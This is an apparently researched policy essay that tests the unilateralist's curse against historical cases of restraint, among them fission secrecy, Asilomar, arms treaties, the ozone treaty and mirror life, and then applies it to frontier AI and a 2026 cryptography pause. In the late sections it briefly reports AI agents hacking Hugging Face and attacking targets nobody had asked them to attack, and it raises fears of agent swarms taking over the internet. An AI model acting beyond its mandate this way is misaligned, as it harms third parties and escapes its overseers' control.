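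MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have had little effect on the war, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

Thomson's warning also makes Joseph Rotblat's decision to speak look less important than Bostrom and colleagues suggest. Thomson had decided to alert the government months before Rotblat confided in his colleagues. Rotblat was therefore probably only one of several people behind the British bomb project, and others would still have raised the alarm if he had stayed silent.

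### The same secret, kept in one country

A second attempt succeeded in the summer of 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send his committee any paper on fission before printing it. The committee held back sensitive papers, showed them to a small group and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part. When Szilard had asked it for help that April, an admiral suggested the scientists censor themselves.

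Some of the withheld results were important. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He was furious when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he didn't realise it.

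Even so, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route in June. They had not seen its connection to fission, so they did not know there was anything to withhold.

These two attempts are about as close to a controlled comparison as history offers, because many of the same people tried to keep much the same secret. They failed across borders but succeeded within one country. However, the war had also changed their minds by the second attempt. France was collapsing when Breit wrote his letters, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told him that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had also stopped publishing when their countries went to war, so Breit didn't need their agreement.

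### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. That July, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. Many laboratories could have done these experiments, and nobody could inspect or punish them. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium still held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

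About 140 people attended, including scientists from the Soviet Union. They disagreed about how large the risks were and whether to continue the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. Most participants supported a compromise that let work resume with precautions that depended on the risk. For some experiments, this meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

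The pause was fairly easy to accept because it delayed only some experiments for a few months. The biologists also depended on the same journals and funding agencies, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked his reputation for a result that others could soon get. The dangers later turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and governments relaxed their rules. The case is good evidence that scientists in different countries can pause research together, but it only weakly supports the idea that they would give up something valuable permanently.

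The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to use the new techniques in weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. It needed only 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so most countries could not block it by refusing to ratify. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

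The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The Soviet Union, a permanent member, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

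Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections could have tested that belief and exposed the Soviet programme. But when negotiators produced a draft inspection system in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats and put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

The Soviet government wanted a weapon that others had promised to give up, and it could expect to keep the weapon secret. Its breach had little to do with an honest mistake about the common good. No country is known to have a comparable programme today, but the Soviet case shows that a lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that none exists.

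### Why few countries have the bomb

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons and many others could probably have built them. Kimball (2018) explains in *The NPT at 50* that under the treaty, countries without the bomb permanently give up trying to get it, and those that have it agree not to help others get it. In return, the nuclear powers promise to help with civilian nuclear technology and to try to eliminate their own weapons, according to the Nuclear Museum.

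The main dispute over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was about who had to give something up. Washington and Moscow also disagreed about NATO's plans to share nuclear weapons, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They designed the treaty so that few countries could block it. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any forty others, whereas the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could not stop it from taking effect.

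International inspectors check that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but they have missed some cheating. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the 1991 Gulf War. Its discovery led to broader inspection powers, which apply only in countries that accept them. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

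Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the fifteen to twenty-five that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that it is debatable how much of this is due to the treaty. American protection gave allies such as Japan less reason to build a bomb, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. A powerful state can sometimes partly fill the role of a common enforcer, at least with countries that depend on it.

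The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), and their conference in May ended without the consensus it needed to adopt a final document. Newsday reports that an important obstacle was a sentence barring Iran from ever trying to get nuclear weapons. The two previous review conferences had also failed, and the president of this one called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the members still said they supported the treaty, and it remains in force. The need for consensus makes an existing treaty hard to improve or abolish.

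### How the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A few large companies made most of them, although any country with a chemical industry could have started making them. Restricting CFCs was mainly a free-rider problem, because each country got the full benefit of its own CFC use and suffered only part of the damage.

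Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and for years governments disagreed about how strong the evidence was and who would profit from a ban. Some European governments suspected that American companies were ahead in developing substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the problem harder to dismiss.

Cutting CFCs was in the United States' own interest. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion with the Montreal Protocol in force. Poorer countries had less to gain, so in 1990 richer countries agreed to pay for them to switch to other chemicals.

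The treaty also limited what a country could gain by refusing to join. It took effect once eleven ratifications covered two thirds of world consumption, and its members then stopped trading CFCs with non-members. Barrett credits this kind of trade threat with turning a dilemma into a coordination game. No single member can veto tighter limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of them can adopt the new limits, which then bind every member. In practice they have relied on consensus, but a country that holds out knows that the others can outvote it.

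Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has almost stopped making CFCs. Scientists found one serious breach by sampling the air, which anyone can do, so no foreign inspector had to enter a factory. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

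Manfred Kohler, in The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, proposes a broader version of the trade threat. Countries would add a clause to their agreements on all kinds of subjects, allowing them to suspend their obligations to a partner that fails to act against an urgent existential risk. One major power could start by insisting on the clause in its own agreements. This might work on a country that is merely slow to act, but it would probably work less well on one that thinks the risk is imaginary. Countries under pressure to give up CFCs also had an easier choice, because they could switch to a substitute.

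### Mirror life before anyone can make it

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life uses almost only one form of each. Amino acids, for example, are nearly always left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

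Nobody can yet create mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts this perhaps ten to thirty years away. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no group is known to be working towards it, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects in the past. It also quotes the UN's scientific advisory board as warning that progress could lower the cost and increase "the range of actors" who might try.

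In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence shows they would not be extremely dangerous. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror organisms would bring few foreseeable benefits, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) points out that nuclear weapons were already in use when experts raised the alarm, and gave their owners a strategic advantage. No country has mirror bacteria yet, so none would have to give them up.

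Scientists still disagree about the danger and about where research should stop. The biochemist David Perrin thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system is weak, and that several common antibiotics should work on them. Others accept the danger but disagree about mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the part of a cell that builds proteins. They could make useful molecules, but they would also remove one of the largest obstacles to mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who studies mirror proteins, wants research to stop well before a living organism, because even a small breach of a later limit could be disastrous. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Swiss foundation GESDA, prefers a few narrow prohibitions to a broad global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

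By late 2026 there were many statements about mirror life but few binding rules. A UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. An American and a Chinese organisation, neither of them a government, jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created", GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for governments, and its leaders include a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

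The strongest measure against mirror organisms is national. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding their creation and encourages other countries to stop this work too. But according to a footnote, stopping all such dangerous research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new law.

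### When a treaty may be easier than a law

That footnote supports an argument against the claim that coordination is harder between nations than within them. A government may struggle to control its own laboratories and companies because they lobby against rules or because its legislature is divided. In 1977, for example, Congress considered several bills to extend the rules on recombinant DNA to private companies. Scientists lobbied against them, and none became law. By contrast, a few heads of government can meet in one room, and each can impose the agreement on everyone in their country.

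Three governments are less likely to all enforce a ban than one government is to enforce its own. If each had an independent 80% chance of banning the research and enforcing the ban, the chance that all three would succeed is 51%. A treaty still looks better than voluntary restraint by laboratories. If 150 laboratories each had an independent 99% chance of voluntarily keeping to a ban, the chance that all of them would do so is only 22%. But this comparison favours the treaty, because it assumes that only the states enforce their bans.

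A treaty can be easier to achieve than a national law only if it makes governments more willing to act. Suppose each of three governments has a 50% chance of passing a ban alone, because its companies fear losing business to foreign rivals, and a 90% chance if the others do the same. The chance that all three pass it together is then 73%, compared with 50% for a single government acting alone.

American CFC manufacturers had fought further regulation at home, partly because it would have left their foreign competitors free to keep making CFCs. In 1986 their trade association came out in support of international limits. A treaty that covered everyone threatened them less than a law that covered only American companies.

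The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear case of national rules lagging behind an international agreement. The United States joined in 1975, and the convention requires each member to prohibit biological weapons within its own territory. But Congress did not make them a specific crime for private citizens until 1990. Even then, possessing plague bacteria was not in itself a crime, so when an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered some by mail in 1995, prosecutors convicted him of fraud for how he obtained them. Congress tightened the rules in 1996 and again in 2001.

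For fifteen years, the American government had not fully written its promise to other countries into domestic law. This supports the view that international agreement can come before domestic law. But the delay also shows the limits of such an agreement, because a treaty usually binds private laboratories only through national law. The delay was not inevitable, since Britain passed its law in 1974, before it ratified.

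Weak domestic support can also stop a treaty. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while an ordinary law needs only a simple majority at the final vote. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. So a divided government is a reason to prefer a treaty only if the treaty would win over some opponents of a national law.

### Visibility and the rewards of holding out

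The number of capable actors explains little about whether restraint succeeded in these cases. Nearly 200 countries gave up CFCs, but two laboratories failed to keep a secret in 1939. What an actor gains by refusing to cooperate and whether others will notice seem to matter more.

| Attempt | What holding out offered | How a breach would come to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Scientific credit and funding | In print | Failed within weeks |
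| Fission in the United States, 1940 | Earlier credit, at the risk of helping Germany | In print | Mostly held |
| Recombinant DNA | Results a few months sooner | Mostly in print | Held until Asilomar |
| Biological weapons | A secret weapon | Accidents, spies and defectors | A huge Soviet breach |
| Nuclear weapons | A deterrent, but often sanctions too | Inspections, spies and test explosions | Nine nuclear states |
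| CFCs | Cheaper chemicals, but lost trade | Air samples | Almost complete success |
| Mirror life | Little that anyone is known to want | Unclear | Nobody can make it yet |

Requiring everyone's consent also made failure more likely. Szilard's plan depended on Joliot's agreement, while the treaties on nuclear weapons and CFCs could take effect without several important countries. Starting without them works if members can put countries that stay out at a disadvantage, or if one outsider can do only limited damage. Such a treaty would offer little protection if a single outsider could release a mirror bacterium.

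States are well placed to restrain mirror life because nobody has to give up much and there is still time to agree. But an agreement would be hard to police because the research can take place in an ordinary laboratory, and a breach could do permanent damage before anyone noticed. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could survive years of illegal emissions because the ozone layer can recover.

### What the record leaves out

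Seven attempts are too few to establish a rule, and they are famous partly because of how they turned out. In 1985, the same table would probably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the evidence of the Soviet programme was still disputed. Other breaches may remain secret until a defector reveals them.

Restraint that worked quietly may also be missing from the historical record. If a government considers a weapon and drops it after a private talk with a rival, the only trace may be a few pages in a closed archive. Weart could describe the papers physicists withheld in 1940 because their letters survived and the secret no longer mattered. A secret that still matters is much harder to study, and a successful effort to keep an idea from spreading might leave no record. These omissions could make cooperation between states look either harder or easier than it is.

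It is also hard to say what would have happened without each agreement. Germany might have failed to build a bomb even if the Americans had published everything, and some countries might have rejected nuclear weapons without a treaty. The disaster people feared from recombinant DNA might never have happened anyway.

Mirror life avoids one of these problems because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. If it becomes possible to make a mirror bacterium and nobody does, researchers can compare that outcome with what scientists and governments promised beforehand, though they will still have to work out whether the promises caused it.

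## How far does the argument fit advanced AI?

Mirror life is easy to renounce because nobody has it and few people want it. Advanced AI, by contrast, already earns several companies large sums, and the US and Chinese governments both see it as a source of power. In 2016 Armstrong singled out future AI as a case where the unilateralist's curse should matter, because it would be a new technology with little regulation and a small chance of an enormous disaster.

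How well the curse fits depends on what a developer is deciding to do. It can train a more capable system, release the system's weights (the files that let anyone with suitable computers run it), publish a dangerous finding, such as a way to break a widely used code, or deploy the system to millions of customers while keeping the weights on its own machines. It can do any of these alone, and the effects can fall on everyone.

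### How many actors could do it?

The leading developers are American. Dan Wang estimates in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how many chips these could cool. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The gap will probably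 last, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

But Chinese companies have also used American technology. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, they have used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November 2026 the American government and American companies moved against all three, and Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone can download a system less than a year behind the best private ones.

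| Initiative | Who could take it alone | Rough number | Chance that at least one does so if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new leading system | The top American companies | 3 | 32% |
| Releasing the weights of a system nine months behind the leaders | The same companies and seven Chinese ones | 10 | 54% |
| Publishing a dangerous finding | Everyone who understands it | 100 | 84% |
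| Deploying an open model carelessly | Anyone with suitable computers | 10,000 | 99% |

These figures are this report's own calculations from the earlier model. They assume an initiative worth −1 and a correlation of 0.5 between actors' errors. The numbers of actors are rough guesses.

The seven Chinese companies are DeepSeek and six start-ups known as the Six Tigers. The count of three American leaders is low, since SpaceX and others also have the computers to compete. The number of actors grows down the table partly because one initiative makes another possible. Others can distil a model after a company deploys it, and anyone else can deploy a model whose weights have been released.

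In this model, a national ban on releasing weights would only slightly reduce the chance that the harmful system is released. If the American government barred its three companies from releasing it, the chance that a Chinese company would do so would still be 48%, compared with 54% when all ten companies are free to release it. However, the ban would prevent a release for about the first nine months, because no Chinese company would have an equally capable system until then.

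### Profit, rivalry and honest mistakes

In its strict form, the curse applies only to actors who are trying to serve the common good. AI companies say they are, but they also have investors. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

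Pursuing profit doesn't necessarily conflict much with the common good. If an AI system killed everyone, its makers would die too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. They would also share in the benefits of better medicine and a richer world. On this view, companies press ahead mainly because they think the risk is small or the benefits are large. They disagree with their critics about facts and values, and neither a race nor the unilateralist's curse is needed to explain why they proceed.

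A company that compares itself with its rivals counts only the danger it adds to the danger they already create. If ten developers each accept an extra 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is almost 10%, although each can truthfully call its own share small. Each also has a lot to gain by taking the risk, because a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money while the leader makes large profits.

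Some people in the industry also believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, will stay ahead forever, because that system will design the next one. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations describes this belief in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) and thinks it is especially strong at Anthropic. He calls it a delusion because he expects companies and armies to take a long time to put even a brilliant model to use. If he is right, developers are racing partly because they overestimate the value of winning.

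Developers' errors are also far from independent, because developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. The correlation of 0.5 in the table is a guess, because nobody has measured it for companies. If the true figure is higher, adding another developer matters less, but a vote among developers also helps less, and governments would need advice from people outside the industry.

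### Does it matter who acts?

Released model weights have the same effects whoever posts them, and so does a published way to break a code. The effects of training a system can depend on who does it, because a careful developer might test the system for months while a careless one might not.

If a careless rival will build the system anyway, a careful company may do some good by building it first, even if it would prefer that nobody built it. This gives each developer an argument for going first that isn't available in the strict version of the curse, where an initiative has the same value whoever takes it.

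The curse then returns in another form, because each developer has to judge how careful it is compared with the others. Suppose five developers are equally careful and each is as likely to overrate itself as to underrate itself. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will think itself more careful than the rest. On average, the most confident of the five will overrate itself by more than the typical error, and it will have the strongest reason to hurry. Real companies probably do worse, since people tend to overrate themselves.

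A company that believes it is the safest developer can learn from rivals' tests that it isn't the safest in every respect. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for blind spots. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, although two other OpenAI models were easier to misuse.

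### Which decisions can a developer take back?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, limit who uses it or add safeguards after something goes wrong. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in 2026 but to limit its strongest computer security abilities to trusted testers at first. If the testers found a serious problem, OpenAI could hold those abilities back. But deployment isn't completely reversible, because a company can't undo an attack or take back outputs that a rival has collected for distillation.

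Although training seems even easier to reverse, because a company can refuse to deploy a system it has trained, the system can do harm during testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The hack harmed a company that had no say in OpenAI's precautions. Thieves could also steal the weights of a system that its makers decided not to release.

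A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights can't retrieve them once people have downloaded the files, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away. A developer that waits can still release the weights later, so doubt is a better reason to delay releasing weights than to delay deploying a model that the developer can switch off.

Delay also has a downside, because open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let hospitals and small companies use it without sending private data to someone else. A rule that gave every developer or government a veto over releases would block many good ones, as in the spoiler case. The permanence of a release matters most for abilities that could cause great harm and that nobody can yet defend against.

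Other developers' restraint is weak evidence that a release is dangerous. The leading American companies keep their best model weights private, but they would do so for profit even if the models were harmless. A company that releases open weights should therefore ask its rivals for their test results.

### The request to pause research on codes

In late 2026 the American government reportedly tried to restrain a few companies' research on encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages depends on mathematical problems that no computer is known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. If somebody found a shortcut, the protection would fail. Governments and companies have begun to replace this encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should resist future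 quantum computers.

At first, AI companies published what they found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Other results stayed private. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it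 feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

*The New York Times* gave a similar account on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had asked the two companies to limit any further research to a small team that worked closely with the agency. The evidence for this request comes from unnamed sources. The NSA has pushed back on the reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to the journalist Maura Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

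The public warning is undisputed. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems, and eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone to speed up the change. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

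On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. They had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They promised to move their own systems to the new codes by the middle of 2027. They announced no pause in research and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs."

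Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has said which codes are affected, or whether the findings break those codes or only weaken them somewhat.

Deciding whether to publish the methods was a clear unilateralist situation. Either company could have published them alone, nobody could have reversed it, and the harm would have been the same whichever company did it. Both held back, and consulting the government gave them a common adviser. But if companies such as Cloudflare received the methods along with the warning, each briefing made secrecy harder by adding people who could reveal them, much as each letter about the hydrogen bomb did in 1979.

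Research into weaknesses in codes fits the curse less well, because its value depends on who does it. The American government would much rather an American company found a weakness than a Chinese company did. The NSA might also want to exploit a weakness as well as repair it. A small team that reported to the agency would keep dangerous knowledge from thieves, but it could also give the agency an advantage over everyone whose data depended on the old codes.

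### Would a pause have bought anything?

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, with time for repairs before dangerous details are published. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing honest researchers won't stop hostile ones. She adds that codes earn trust by surviving attacks. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

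Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which is good evidence for her view. A Chinese laboratory with somewhat weaker models can probably do the same. A pause in the United States might therefore delay the discovery by roughly the American lead of six to nine months, or by less if China is further ahead in this field than in AI generally.

A delay of that length is worthless if everyone just waits, but could be valuable if banks and governments use it to replace their codes. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own, which would use up much of the delay. Organisations with older computers and fewer engineers will take longer. Goldwasser's objection is also weaker when the concern is theft, because a spy could steal a result faster than a rival could find it, and a result that nobody has worked out can't be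 stolen.

The benefit of more research also depends on which codes it targets. Defenders learn little from better attacks on codes the world is already abandoning, because they know they have to replace them. A flaw in the replacements would be worth finding now, before everyone has adopted them. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, one of the main foundations of the new codes. Goldwasser notes that the proposed attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer to threaten systems in use. A narrower pause would have made more sense than a pause on all cryptographic research, which would have stopped this useful work along with the more dangerous kind.

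Whatever the NSA asked for, the agency needed to reach only a few companies, all of which were subject to American law and had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It had no comparable way to reach DeepSeek. A request to Beijing would have had to describe what Chinese researchers should avoid, which would have told them where to look. This made the international problem harder than the national one, even apart from enforcement.

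### What governments can require

A company can refuse a request, at least formally. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret vetting may stop a dangerous release, but outsiders can't check whether the agency judges well or whether it rejects models for reasons other than safety.

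Published American law is more modest. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed later that year, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. The fine is also far too small to make a company that spends billions on computers demand a much higher estimate before going ahead, as the fine did in the model of the curse described earlier.

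Export law is stronger, because it lets the Commerce Department forbid a sale. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions a rule on remote access to advanced American AI technology that the department issued in November 2026. It also reports that about $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military despite the controls. American export regulations have also long exempted most technology that its owner has published, even though publishing a model's weights is the one form of export that nobody can reverse.

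Chinese law gives the government more control over what reaches the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms. But the measures exempt research on systems that a developer does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a powerful system without breaking the rules.

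China's 2021 regulations on security flaws in network products are also relevant to the cryptography case. They give manufacturers two days to report a flaw to the government, and they forbid people from passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. It is less clear whether a weakness in mathematics counts as a flaw in a product. If it does, a Chinese company that found the same weakness as OpenAI and Anthropic could legally warn the Chinese government but not the US government.

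Published law in both countries therefore mainly regulates companies' services and exports. It regulates training much less, and the American rules are weakest for open weights. Each government could pass stronger laws for its own companies, but neither can license a laboratory in the other country. The United States can only make a foreign laboratory's work more expensive, by withholding chips and access to models.

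### Telling a curse from a race

One could identify which problem a developer has by asking whether it would still go ahead if it knew that nobody else would. A developer that would go ahead may be making the unilateralist's mistake. If it would hold back, it is in a race, and better information about the danger won't be enough to stop it.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that any slowdown in AI would require coordinated action around the world, according to gentic news' *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*. Companies in a race would be expected to say this, but it is also convenient for companies that are raising money, since they can sound cautious without slowing down. Neither proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown. Lobbying hard for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals would be stronger evidence that they want one.

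The curse applies best to decisions about releasing open weights or publishing dangerous research. People sincerely disagree about the benefits of openness, one release is enough, and its effects hardly depend on who made it. A developer that wants to avoid a harmful release should consult people who don't share its data or its enthusiasm, and should wait if they are worried about permanent harm.

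A race explains the hurry to train more capable systems better than the unilateralist's curse does. The leading developers are all training them already, so none of them is showing restraint that the others could learn from, and one more developer adds to the danger rather than deciding the outcome. Persuading only the most optimistic company to hold back would change little. Each company would need some assurance that the others were slowing down too, which a national government can provide for its own companies but not for foreign ones.

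The two diagnoses also differ on whether it is good to have fewer capable actors. Under the curse, fewer is almost always better, which is an argument for keeping chips from China. But Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI industry might be stabilising, because the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while no other country had them. One historical case is weak evidence, and atomic bombs deter in a way that AI may not. Still, chip controls can make a rival more hostile, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity always makes disaster more likely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as between strict enforcement of these controls and a more transactional approach to China, with a middle path the most likely result.

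Sharing information also has mixed effects. If a Chinese and an American laboratory exchanged evidence that a certain kind of system tends to deceive its makers, both would have more reason to hold back. But news of each other's progress could make the race more dangerous, as it can in that model.

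## Can restraint on AI begin with one company or country, or does it need an agreement?

Restraint can begin with one developer, but most of its value depends on whether others follow. A company that stops building leaves its rivals free to continue, and any one of them can still release a dangerous model to the whole world. Suppose ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, for a total of 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls only to 8.6%. If three more follow, it falls to 5.9%. But if no others stop, and a careless rival takes over the first company's customers and doubles its own risk, the total returns to 9.6%.

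A mistaken halt is easier to correct than a mistaken launch, although the company loses money and part of its lead. A halt also doesn't block anyone else's work, so the principle of conformity gives the company no reason to wait for a majority. But the company does need to know how its rivals will respond.

### The September call to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers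 need to study, but argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic took only the first of his three steps alone. It promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The other two steps were common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, which would need government support, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

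The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that progress should slow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a fellow there, says the companies see their position as a prisoners' dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to consider their planned share sales, at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week.

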